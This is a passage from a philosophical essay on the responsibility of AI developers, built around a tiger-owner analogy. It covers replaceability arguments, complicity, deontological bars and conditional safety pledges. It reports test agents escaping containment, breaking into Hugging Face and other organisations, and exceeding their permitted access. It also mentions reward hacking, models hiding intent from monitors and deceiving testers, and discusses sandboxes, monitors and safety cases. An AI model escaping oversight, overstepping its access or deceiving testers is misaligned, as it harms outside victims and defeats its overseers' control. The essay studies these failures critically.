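An AI developer might say, for example, that researchers need dangerous models to learn how to control them. If this is true, it could justify building such a model in a secure laboratory, but not selling it to the public.

### People who never agreed to take part

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could attack software and had meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

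Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible for the intrusion. The company had rebuilt the compromised servers, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It found no sign that public models had been tampered with, but advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes a later statement that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test.

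OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it the next day with the break-in and told Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) made its involvement public on 21 July. It later added that its agents had used four accounts on other services during the attack and had taken over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI notified service owners, reported security flaws to a software maker, helped Hugging Face investigate and gave it access to models to improve its defences.

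These remedies are technical, but if Vera must pay for damage even when she was careful, Hugging Face could also ask OpenAI to pay for the rebuilding without proving that OpenAI was careless.

However, there is considerable evidence of carelessness. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other agents. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of a service in its research systems. It took the service offline, fixed some of the weaknesses, and resumed cybersecurity tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road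 ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have led to an earlier response, and says that the incident "should never have occurred".

By 25 July, OpenAI had ended all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It also paused some training of models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. The duty to stop requires such steps, but OpenAI took them only after the harm to Hugging Face, rather than when the warnings came.

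Anthropic's models entered the systems of three organisations during tests that should have stayed inside simulated environments. The earliest incident was in April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, identified the three incidents the next day and tried to notify the organisations on 27 July, but reached only two.

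Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reports that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the intrusion. They depended on Anthropic to tell them. Anthropic took about three months to start looking, then only four days to find the incidents and send the notices. A duty to disclose achieves little unless the developer also has a duty to find out what its models have done.

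Anthropic's partner in these tests was an outside company, Irregular, but Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is the right attitude towards the victims. A neighbour bitten by Vera's tiger shouldn't have to work out whether to blame her or her fence-builder before anyone helps him.

### "The AI did it"

Neither company asked its models to attack these organisations, but blaming the AI would be like Vera blaming the tiger. That doesn't answer her neighbour's complaint, which is that she kept a dangerous animal without controlling it. We might excuse the owner of a gentle spaniel that bit someone without warning, but OpenAI had a warning, because its agents had already escaped containment once.

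It's also not much of an excuse that the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. Even if the tiger escapes through a forgotten drain that Vera couldn't have known about, she could have foreseen that a tiger would look for a way out.

The defence is more plausible if AI agents are like people. When an employee robs a bank during his lunch break, we usually blame him, not his employer. One of OpenAI's agents wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", while others declined to take part because they judged the attack unethical. Perhaps such agents can be responsible for what they do.

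Even so, the company would remain responsible. If an employer knowingly hires a burglar, gives him the keys to every office and sends the supervisor home, we blame both the employer and the burglar for the theft. An AI developer does more than this employer, because it also shapes its models' motives. OpenAI found that training had rewarded increasingly complex forms of cheating, which may have contributed to the attack. OpenAI also had a way to restrain the models. In a test it designed after the attack, running them with ChatGPT's standard instructions and controls could reduce their tendency to compromise computer systems more than a hundredfold.

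### "Nobody meant any harm"

A developer might also say that it foresaw a risk of harm but didn't intend the harm. The doctrine of double effect gives weight to that distinction, but it doesn't excuse carelessness. For example, a pilot who bombs a munitions factory may not attack while the families nearby are at home if he could just as easily attack while they are away.

A man who drives past a school at 150 kilometres an hour may intend only to get to work on time, but he is reckless because he knows the danger and has no good enough reason to create it. If he kills a child, he is guilty of recklessness, though not of deliberate killing. Schneier compares the attack on Hugging Face with the Morris worm, another escaped experiment, which spread across the early internet in 1988, and asks why OpenAI hasn't faced charges. Whatever the law should do, the victims of an escaped experiment have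 a complaint even if the experimenter wished them well.

The heads of the AI companies can't plead ignorance. Häggström points out that in 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk at 10 to 25 percent. Both signed an open letter about the risk of extinction. If they had sincerely thought the danger was negligible, they might at most have been negligent. Because they recognize the danger, they are reckless unless they have a good enough reason to create it. A deontologist whose only absolute constraint is against intended killing can therefore still condemn a developer as reckless.

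### Can tests prove that a system is safe?

Developers test their models before releasing them. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in 2023. Under this framework, OpenAI would test a model's abilities in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomous action, and rate the risk in each area from low to critical. The highest rating would determine what OpenAI was allowed to do with the model. Other leading companies have similar frameworks. Häggström argues that such tests can't meet the burden of proof, for three reasons.

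Testers can try only a finite number of situations, and a released model will encounter many others. People kept discovering new abilities in leading models for months after release. In 2026, OpenAI employees began using a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model failed in ways the company's existing tests hadn't captured, which led the company to pause access.

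A capable model may also deceive its testers, for example by hiding what it can do. The developer can then trust the results only if it already knows that the model won't deceive the testers, which is part of what it needs to find out. The July incident partly supports this objection. Some agents reasoned about how the test would grade them, but they were trying to raise their scores, not to appear weaker than they were.

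Häggström's remaining objection is that a model has to run before anyone can test it. If it is dangerously good at manipulating people, the testers will be the first people it can manipulate. The attack on Hugging Face showed that this problem extends beyond manipulation. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so a test before release came too late to protect anyone from it.

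Häggström goes too far when he calls the procedure "strictly speaking, useless", because tests can reveal danger even if they can't prove safety. Zvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it deceived users more than its predecessor did and was more inclined to exceed its instructions. Similarly, an inspector's push can show Vera that her fence is weak, even if a fence that stays up has only been shown to withstand an inspector.

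Saunders ranks the kinds of evidence a developer might offer. A mathematical proof would be best, but nobody knows how to state the risks of AI mathematically. A theory that allowed precise estimates of the risk would be next best, but he thinks this is probably impossible too. He puts third an argument for safety that scientists broadly accept and experiments support, followed by extensive testing that finds no dangerous abilities. He ranks patching a known dangerous behaviour much lower, because a developer who doesn't understand the fault can't know how many similar ones remain. He ranks "vibes" last, meaning the impression of people who have used the system a little and noticed nothing alarming.

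Saunders would forbid significant risks to others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the costs wouldn't be enough, but perhaps ten times would. This margin protects people against a developer's errors, but it may not satisfy a rights theorist, since even a tenfold ratio could combine large gains for some people with grave danger to others. Saunders says his approach is closer to rule consequentialism, which judges acts by the rules that would be best for people to adopt.

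### Safety cases

The arguments that Saunders ranks just below precise theory are called safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long used them in safety-critical industries. They state what must be true for the system to be safe, divide this into smaller claims and give evidence for each. Vera might argue that the tiger can't jump the fence, dig under it or open the gate. A neighbour could then look for a way out that she had missed.

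On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed extending this approach to training. Developers would need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company concedes that it is hard to make these cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

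According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, OpenAI's training safety guidelines call for documents on how developers train the model to behave well, confine it and monitor it. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report, and the training team must reply to it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. A run stops automatically if nobody responds to an important alarm in time. After a serious incident, the company should publish its findings and notify affected outsiders as soon as possible. Zvi isn't sure the plan would be enough, but thinks it would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

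The proposal answers some of Häggström's objections. Requiring evidence before training continues could protect people from models that are never released. An argument that a model can't escape would also cover situations that nobody had tested, and wouldn't depend on the model's honesty. But whoever makes the argument would have to anticipate what a more capable model might do, and in July OpenAI's agents found weaknesses in a sandbox that the company had tested and validated.

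Monitoring helps only if a model's reasoning reveals what it is about to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that a model is harder to monitor when it leaves its intention to cheat out of its written reasoning. Monitoring therefore does not fully solve the deception problem.

The veto also belongs to the company's own leaders, who have an interest in finishing the run. A dissenting report gives the endangered public something like an advocate, but the public doesn't choose the advocate and can't appeal. A rights theorist would want reviewers who don't work for the company.

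A developer that only aspires to make a safety case hasn't met the burden of proof, just as Vera can't keep the tiger in her garden while she works towards a fence. Less rigorous documents may be enough for a model that could at worst cause limited and repairable damage, but not for a system that might kill everyone.

### When a safety test wrongs someone

AI developers may test what their models can do in a cyberattack, but they may not endanger outsiders in the process, just as a car maker may run crash tests but not on a busy street. To find out what a model could do if misused, developers run it without some of its usual safeguards. OpenAI tested models that were less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic kept its models' safety training but ran them without the filters and monitoring that normally prevent misuse. These tests are worthwhile, but a model with fewer safeguards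 needs stronger containment.

A test breaches the duty of care if it exposes outsiders to a foreseeable danger that the tester could have avoided without losing the information it needed. By this standard, OpenAI's test was probably a breach. The company already had monitors that check models' reasoning for signs of danger, but didn't run them on these tests. A monitor that only alerted staff wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from measuring what the models could do. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company has improved the monitors since the attack. But OpenAI didn't need hindsight to respond to the alarm in June, and stopping the test then would only have delayed its work.

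A tester who means to keep a model inside a simulation should check before the test begins that the model can't reach the internet. Anthropic's case is simpler in one respect, because this check doesn't make the test less informative.

The same question arises for public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models. The institute found 19 instances in which Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks, according to a headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. Suppose an agent in such a test contacts a volunteer who maintains free software, and he spends an evening reviewing harmful code that he believes came from a colleague. He has the same claim against the institute to due care, an explanation and an apology as he would have against a company. The institute doesn't profit from the test, and its purpose is to protect people like him, but that doesn't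 excuse it from these duties, just as an ambulance driver who may run a red light to reach a patient may not run one to practise.

Developers can reply that releasing an untested model would be worse. That is true, but they could also choose not to build it. A drug company needs to know whether its drug is safe, but it may not put the drug in a town's water supply to find out. If it has no acceptable way to test the drug, it has to abandon the drug.

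OpenAI now says that it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to wider use, and that the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access. These measures would have given Hugging Face much better protection. They might not be enough for a superhuman system, which could persuade an employee to let it out. Employees could accept the danger to themselves, as test drivers do, but they couldn't accept it on everyone else's behalf. A developer would therefore need strong evidence that it could contain such a system before training it. Without that evidence, even a safety test would wrong the people it endangered.

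## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

According to the replaceability argument, if a developer stops, a less careful rival will build the same system and the public will be in more danger. A developer can give this as its reason for refusing to stop, even while admitting that it has no proof of safety.

1. If we don't build superhuman AI, others will.
2. We are more careful than they are, so the total risk is lower if we take part.
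3. It is permissible to take part in a dangerous activity if that lowers the total risk.
4. So we may build superhuman AI.

A person offered a job at the company can reason in the same way. If she turns it down, the company will hire someone who cares less about safety. The risk is therefore lower if she accepts, so accepting is permissible.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends the second premise. He helped found Anthropic believing that a careful company could lower the risk from the whole industry, mainly by setting an example. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take more interest in the practice. He denies that he wants to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, which is the plan of the company in Gamble.

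The argument needs its second premise, though some people rely on the first alone. They say that AI is coming whatever they do, so their own work makes no difference. But if two factories each pour a lethal dose of poison into a village well, each owner can truthfully say that the villagers would have died anyway. If this excused one owner, it would excuse both, and nobody would have wronged the villagers.

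### An invented example

Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 20 percent if a careful company stays out of AI development and 18 percent if it takes part. The company reduces the risk from its rivals' systems by 7 percentage points, to 13, by setting an example and publishing its research, but its own systems add 5 points.

A consequentialist approves, because expected deaths fall from 1.66 billion to about 1.49 billion. A constraint may still forbid the company to take part. The surgeon in Transplant must not kill one patient even to stop two other surgeons from killing theirs. Likewise, the company might not be allowed to impose a 5 percent risk of death on everyone to prevent others from imposing a 7 percent risk.

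The company will answer that nobody is in the position of the surgeon's victim, since each person's risk falls by two percentage points. This is a good answer, but it is weaker than the word "anyway" suggests, because other companies may build superhuman AI anyway and, in the example, there is still an 80 percent chance that everyone survives it. If the company's failures are as likely in those cases as in the others, 4 of the 5 percentage points of risk it creates come from cases where everyone would otherwise have lived. It also has a 6 percent chance of saving everyone when they would otherwise have died. A person who gains on balance from this gamble could still object that the company took it without asking her.

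The company must also show that it couldn't have done the good without the harm. If its staff had instead run a research institute that built nothing dangerous, and removed just 3 points of the rivals' risk, the total risk would have been 17 percent. Even a consequentialist should then prefer the institute. In this example, the company's case fails if its staff could have removed more than 2 points from outside.

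The figure of 20 percent is also hard to know, because rivals may race partly in response to the company. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's efforts to stay in front encourage others to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. He considers those practices woefully inadequate, so he thinks the harm from racing outweighs the benefit of spreading them. If the rivals would have posed a risk of only 17 percent had the company never existed, its entry made everyone less safe.

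A careful company that builds AI may also make building it look respectable. The commentator Liron Shapira, quoted in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), complained that if Anthropic builds AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". This effect would be difficult to measure, but any total of the company's effects should include it.

### The chemist and the camp guard

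Bernard Williams discussed a similar argument in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist with poor health and small children, can't find work. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously. A utilitarian would tell George to accept.

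Williams thought this was the wrong answer. He held that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, and that a theory treating George's research and the other man's as interchangeable leaves out George's integrity. George can't be expected to set aside the commitments that shape his life whenever someone else's plans make that useful.

Integrity is a weak reason to refuse if much depends on the job. If the zealous chemist finishes a weapon two years sooner, its victims could ask why George's commitments mattered more than their lives. A reason that refers to the victims would be stronger, and the case of the camp guard suggests one. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Deontological Bars?*, Scott Alexander recalls a Twitter poll about whether you would become a concentration camp guard if you expected to get away with being only 90 percent as brutal as your average coworker.

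Suppose the average guard at a prison camp beats ten prisoners a day, and a new guard would beat nine. He would spare one person a beating each day, which is a real benefit. But each of the nine could complain that he beat her, and the fact that another guard would have done it doesn't answer her complaint. Most people think it would be wrong for him to take the job, even though the camp would be slightly less terrible if he did.

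Suppose instead that he could avoid beating anyone and would smuggle bread to the prisoners. They might beg him to take the job. He would still help keep them imprisoned, but he would have a much better defence, because he would not be committing the worst wrongs himself and the victims would want him there. Neither fact affects the replaceability argument, which depends only on how much suffering there would be with him and without him.

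An engineer who makes a dangerous model more powerful, on the grounds that her replacement would work more eagerly, resembles George or the brutal guard. A researcher who looks for ways to stop the model from killing anyone is more like the guard who brings bread, but this comparison is too favorable to her if her research also makes the model easier to sell.

### Degrees of complicity

A researcher who endangers nobody directly may still be complicit in her employer's wrongdoing. On causal theories of complicity, she is complicit if she contributes to it. She can contribute even if she is replaceable, just as a getaway driver helps a robber escape even if a second driver was waiting round the corner.

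Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), holds people accountable for the wrongs of a group when they intentionally take part in its project, even if their own part changes nothing. He discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that no single crew made much difference to the destruction, though each took part in it. On this view, an AI company's employees can't excuse themselves by pointing to its thousands of other employees. It matters more whether they share the company's aim of building the system. A researcher who joins in the hope of slowing the project down shares less of that aim than one who wants it to succeed.

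Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a matter of degree and argue that it is sometimes right to be complicit. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, aid agencies fed refugees in camps that the killers largely controlled. The killers took some of the aid, so agencies that stayed were helping them, but leaving meant abandoning hungry people. An agency could reasonably conclude that it should stay even though staying made it complicit.

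If an AI safety researcher's company wrongs everyone by racing, she bears some responsibility, but she may have a sufficient justification, like the driver who smashes the farmer's gate. She would need to show that her work protects people and that she couldn't protect them equally well from outside the company.

### A researcher who thinks nobody should build it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith faced this choice in November 2025, when he left the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the probability that companies' AI technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing this catastrophe or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this directly.

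He writes that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk". Ideally no single government would be in that position either, though he is less sure this is achievable. He also thinks nobody has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky or to have weaker AI systems solve the problem, even though those systems may be faulty or working against their makers.

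Carlsmith doesn't think the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI currently justify the risk. He thinks this is probably true even for someone who cares only about people alive today, or only about herself, because a few years' delay would make superintelligence safer. Only the expectation that someone else will build it could justify trying to build it. Even then, people can misuse the argument, for example when someone says that others will build it anyway and he wants "to be part of the action".

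Carlsmith thinks companies and governments could in principle solve the problem by ensuring that nobody builds superintelligence until people know far better how to do so safely. But he doesn't infer that Anthropic should now shut down alone. One argument for doing so is that the AI race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. If so, perhaps Anthropic should follow the policy it would want every company to follow. Carlsmith replies that some companies would race whatever anyone else did, so Anthropic's choice isn't connected to theirs in the way the argument requires. He does think a time may come when Anthropic should leave the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

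Carlsmith believes that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because it can study dangerous models, share evidence of danger and support regulation. He distrusts this argument where these activities would cripple the company's business. But he wouldn't necessarily refuse to work at a company that did more harm than good. He thinks an employee should expect by default to strengthen whatever her employer is doing, but that her own work may push in a better direction. He recognises that this doesn't settle whether a constraint forbids her to work there. He relies on a "reasonably strong intuition" that safety researchers such as Hubinger act rightly in staying.

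One commenter on Carlsmith's post thought it read as a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith was straining to justify taking the job. Another replied that Carlsmith weighed the objections differently. The first commenter's better point was that Carlsmith had neglected the obvious option of opposing the companies from outside, perhaps by campaigning for an international treaty. Carlsmith does discuss this kind of work, but he doubts that it is always best done from outside, since companies can also support restraint. He declines to share his reasons for preferring Anthropic to his other personal options, so readers can't check the comparison on which his justification depends.

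His position is at least consistent. A carpenter who thinks nobody should keep a tiger in a garden may still repair Vera's fence, but he would have to stop if the repairs mainly encouraged her to buy a second tiger. His intuition about Hubinger gives his position weaker support, because people often judge too kindly the choices of those they know and admire.

It is also doubtful that many employees could rely on Carlsmith's reasoning. In *Debate*, Ben and Lawrence argued for and against working at such companies, with sides assigned at random. Ben allowed it for people with a concrete way to prevent the catastrophe, people able to expose wrongdoing, and a few others. Lawrence granted that such people could exist but guessed that there were fewer than ten among the thousands who had joined an AI company citing safety. Salaries and social pressure lead people to think they are exceptions, and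 few decide in advance what would make them quit.

As a remedy, Ben proposed that a new employee meet three outsiders every quarter and promise to resign if two of them told her to. She could also publish her red lines before she started. Lawrence doubted that many people would agree to this or that companies would hire those who did. If he is right about the companies, that is a reason not to work for them. Carlsmith has made a weaker commitment. He published his views beforehand and undertook to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave.

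### Rules that others already break

Alexander tries to find a rule that could settle such cases in an essay that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast released as audio on 20 May 2026. He writes about "constraint consequentialists", who try to do good but accept some hard-and-fast rules, such as the rule against assassinating elected leaders. He calls these rules deontological bars. Someone who thinks that a killing would improve the world is probably wrong. Even if she is right, far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than are, and everyone is safer if none of them act on that belief.

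The same reasoning counts against the replaceability argument, though Alexander doesn't apply it there. Suppose ten founders each believe that their company would lower the total risk from 20 to 18 percent. One is right, but each of the other nine would raise the risk by one percentage point. If all ten act on their belief, the risk rises to 27 percent. A founder who knows this should ask why she is likely to be the one who is right.

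Alexander considers several ways to define a deontological bar. He begins with a version of Kant's rule, that one should act as if one's maxim would become a general law. This forbids assassination, but it also seems to require Ukraine to abolish its army even though other countries would keep theirs, because the world would be better if every country abolished its army.

Alexander then tries the rule "Don't be the first person to defect from a generally functioning norm." It lets Ukraine keep its army, because other countries have armies. But people eager to break a norm will always find signs that it no longer functions. Alexander also thinks he shouldn't exaggerate the merits of a charity on his blog, yet the rule would let him, since plenty of people spread mild misinformation online.

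Alexander's final version of the rule forbids acts that would be bad if everyone did them, unless the norm against them has broken down and following it would mean cooperating while one's enemy defects. Ukraine can therefore keep its army, but Alexander has to be honest, because other bloggers' misinformation doesn't doom him to lose. He thinks he would still be bound if honesty lost him 10 percent of his subscribers, but he is unsure how large a disadvantage would release him.

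By this standard, Alexander concludes that supporting the most responsible AI company is permissible. Any norm against supporting AI companies has collapsed, since they employ tens of thousands of people and have hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. No other group is refraining from supporting the worst companies because it expects him to refrain too. He concedes that the same rule would allow someone to become a camp guard if he would be slightly less brutal than the person who would otherwise take the job. To forbid that, Alexander would have to act as if everyone followed his rule, but then he couldn't explain why Ukraine may keep its army.

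A believer in rights can explain both cases. Alexander's rule concerns fairness among people who might keep or break a norm, and it leaves out the people they harm. The prisoner isn't a party to any bargain among guards, so she keeps her claim not to be beaten however many guards break the norm. A Ukrainian soldier uses force against invaders, who have no claim on him to let them conquer his country. An AI company is more like the guard in that it endangers billions of people who aren't racing against it. It differs from him if it lowers the total risk to each of those people, but it has to show that it does, and showing that its rivals behave worse isn't enough.

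A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested universalising a conditional policy instead of a single act, such as countries agreeing to "disarm when everyone will, and never be the first to escalate". This solves the problem about Ukraine but not the one about the guard, who could adopt the policy of resigning when all the other guards do. The policy demands more of AI companies than Alexander's rule does, because a company that followed it would have to look for ways to slow down together with other companies and take them when they came.

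Alexander also considers whether a bar forbids mass campaigns for a pause. Campaigners may have to ally with people they dislike, chant slogans and recruit TikTok influencers, and they can't fully control who joins them. He observes that the norm against using mass politics hardly functions. He would still object if the movement became as bad as the worst existing ones, and wonders whether the limit might be "don't do worse than average". He concludes that neither the campaigners nor the supporters of AI companies are currently violating a bar.

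An activist among the commenters accused him of equating helping to build something likely to kill everyone, which the activist called an obvious evil, with forming a coalition that includes distasteful people. Calling the first act obviously evil assumes too much, but the two acts do differ. A campaigner wrongs nobody by marching beside someone unpleasant, though she would wrong people by lying to them. Whether activists may use violence is a separate question.

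### What the employee believes

*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander on the forum LessWrong, argues that neither kind of work can break a bar in itself. Nobody thinks it wrong to support a company that uses AI to help puppies. People object to supporting frontier developers because they expect these companies to cause great harm. On this view, a supporter breaks the bar only if she also expects great harm. If she doesn't, critics should tell her she has the facts wrong instead of accusing her of breaking a rule.

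One commenter objected that rules exist to override people's calculations, including calculations that tell them to break the rule. If each person's beliefs decided whether a rule applied, the commenter argued, the rule couldn't coordinate people who disagree. The essay's author answered that a single rule can refer to beliefs. For example, a host who forbids guests to smash his glasses on purpose doesn't blame a guest who drops one by accident.

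The harder problem is ignorance that is a person's own fault. A landlord might suspect that a boiler leaks carbon monoxide but avoid having it tested, so that he can sincerely say he doesn't know. If blame depends only on a person's actual beliefs, he escapes it by avoiding the test. An AI engineer who never opens her company's risk reports would escape blame in the same way.

The bar should therefore depend on what a person would believe after taking reasonable care to find out, which is also Oberdiek's standard for risk. How much care is reasonable depends on the stakes and on how easily she can learn more. An engineer whose company's head has warned of catastrophe has reason to investigate. If she studies the arguments and still finds them unconvincing, as Klainerman does, she may be mistaken, but she isn't like the landlord. She should distrust her conclusion somewhat if her salary depends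 on it.

The same standard applies to the belief that others will build the technology. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would make an atomic bomb first. Germany was far from making one, but their belief was reasonable because they couldn't have known that. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, when he learned that the Germans had given up, but most of his colleagues stayed. Someone who relies on the replaceability argument has to keep checking whether others would still build the technology, and accept that she may have to leave her job if they wouldn't.

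### Stopping only if others stop

Anthropic used to promise that it would delay dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* summarizes this as a promise to stop training if a model reached a certain threshold, unless the company could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic replaced the promise on 24 February 2026.

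Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which no party acting alone can secure the result they all want. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

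Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it had a significant lead, it would wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost the lead. If all its relevant competitors had strong safety measures, it would wait until its own were at least as good. Anthropic did not promise to delay in a close race if even one relevant competitor lacked strong safety measures, which is when the danger may be greatest.

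Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on what it had promised. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant thought it would be odd to read "we will delay" as "we will delay unless others don't". Anthropic's own account supports the participant's view, since it describes the old commitment as applying regardless of what other developers did. But the policy had an amendment procedure, so nobody could be sure the commitment would last.

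A rival's behaviour can release someone from a promise if the promise depended on it. Vera's promise to give up the tiger once it could climb didn't depend on whether anyone else in the street kept tigers. If a second owner moves in, her neighbour may release her from the promise, but she can't release herself. Competition is an even weaker excuse for Anthropic, because a promise to pause was supposed to withstand that very pressure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz gives the company some credit, since breaking a commitment openly shows more integrity than breaking it silently later. Openness gives people a chance to protect themselves, but it doesn't cancel what the company owed them. And if it was already wrong to build a system that nobody could control, withdrawing a promise not to build one doesn't make it permissible.

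The employees' letter of July 2026, which asked the US government to prepare for a possible slowdown, was also a call for conditional restraint. Someone who keeps her job because others would carry on without her has a special reason to sign such a letter. If she would rather everyone stopped, she should help make that possible. But signing is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and it doesn't make her own work any safer.

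Amodei went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed that each company give independent evaluators the access an employee would have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access whatever other companies did. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this lets outsiders check what Anthropic does but doesn't commit it to slowing down. Amodei wrote that pacing development doesn't mean halting it.

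The reaction to his essay may weaken the first premise of the replaceability argument. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support. If they meant it, none of these companies can defend itself by saying that the others are determined to race. They resemble two drivers speeding through a town who have each shouted that they would slow down if the other did. A pedestrian could fairly tell either of them to brake. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) rejects the premise more generally, arguing that no AI future is inevitable because regulation changes what companies find profitable.

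Some developers may still go on whatever Anthropic and OpenAI do, so the premise isn't simply false. Alberto also reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. But how soon other developers would catch up matters as much as whether they would try. If the nearest determined rival is a year behind, a leading company could stop for most of that year without being overtaken. Anthropic accepts this in principle, because under the new policy it is to wait while it has a significant lead.

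In November Anthropic showed that it could delay some work on its own. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that it postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The company also decided to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable successors, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. If he thinks safety requires the longer wait, the company is meeting less than a quarter of its own standard. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify the six-week delay, because Anthropic is the only source for both the old date and the new one.

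The duty not to endanger people differs from duties that depend on what others do. A villager needn't carry sandbags to a flood wall that nobody else will help to build, because a few bags would protect no one. In the invented example, the careful company's systems would impose a 5 percent risk of death on a farmer in Kenya, and her claim against the company is the same whether it has one rival or ten. The rivals' conduct can affect only the company's justification for infringing that claim. If her total risk is lower because the company takes part, and no safer option would protect her equally well, she has much less reason to complain. If the company takes part merely to avoid losing customers to a rival, the rival's conduct gives her no reason to accept the danger.

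A company that says it would stop if others did should therefore be able to tell the farmer which others it means and what evidence would convince it that they had stopped. In June 2026 the newsletter Tech Trenches wrote that Anthropic's first pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, and called it "a pledge that never has to be kept" because at least one rival never would. Such a pledge gives the farmer hardly any protection, since one reckless competitor can defeat it even from far behind. She would be better protected if the company promised to stop unless an independent evaluator judged that a particular competitor was close enough to overtake it.

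## How far states may use coercion to reduce the risk

The Kenyan farmer can't make an AI company keep its promise to stop, but a government can turn the promise into a legal duty and punish those who ignore it. People demand that a government protect their lives, and it fails children if it lets a firm store explosives beside their school. They also demand that it not coerce them without sufficient grounds, and it wrongs shopkeepers if it closes every shop that sells matches.

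### The duty to protect life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because AI might cause human extinction. They combine the human right to life with the precautionary principle, which began in environmental law as a rule for dealing with uncertain dangers.

1. When serious or irreversible damage threatens, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Governments adopted this wording in the Rio Declaration of 1992.
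2. The principle now reaches beyond the environment, since states have written it into agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety.
3. Many AI experts fear that AI could cause extinction and others disagree, so the danger is irreversible but uncertain, as the principle requires.
4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives, as well as not to kill them arbitrarily. The threat may come from a disease, a flood or a private company.
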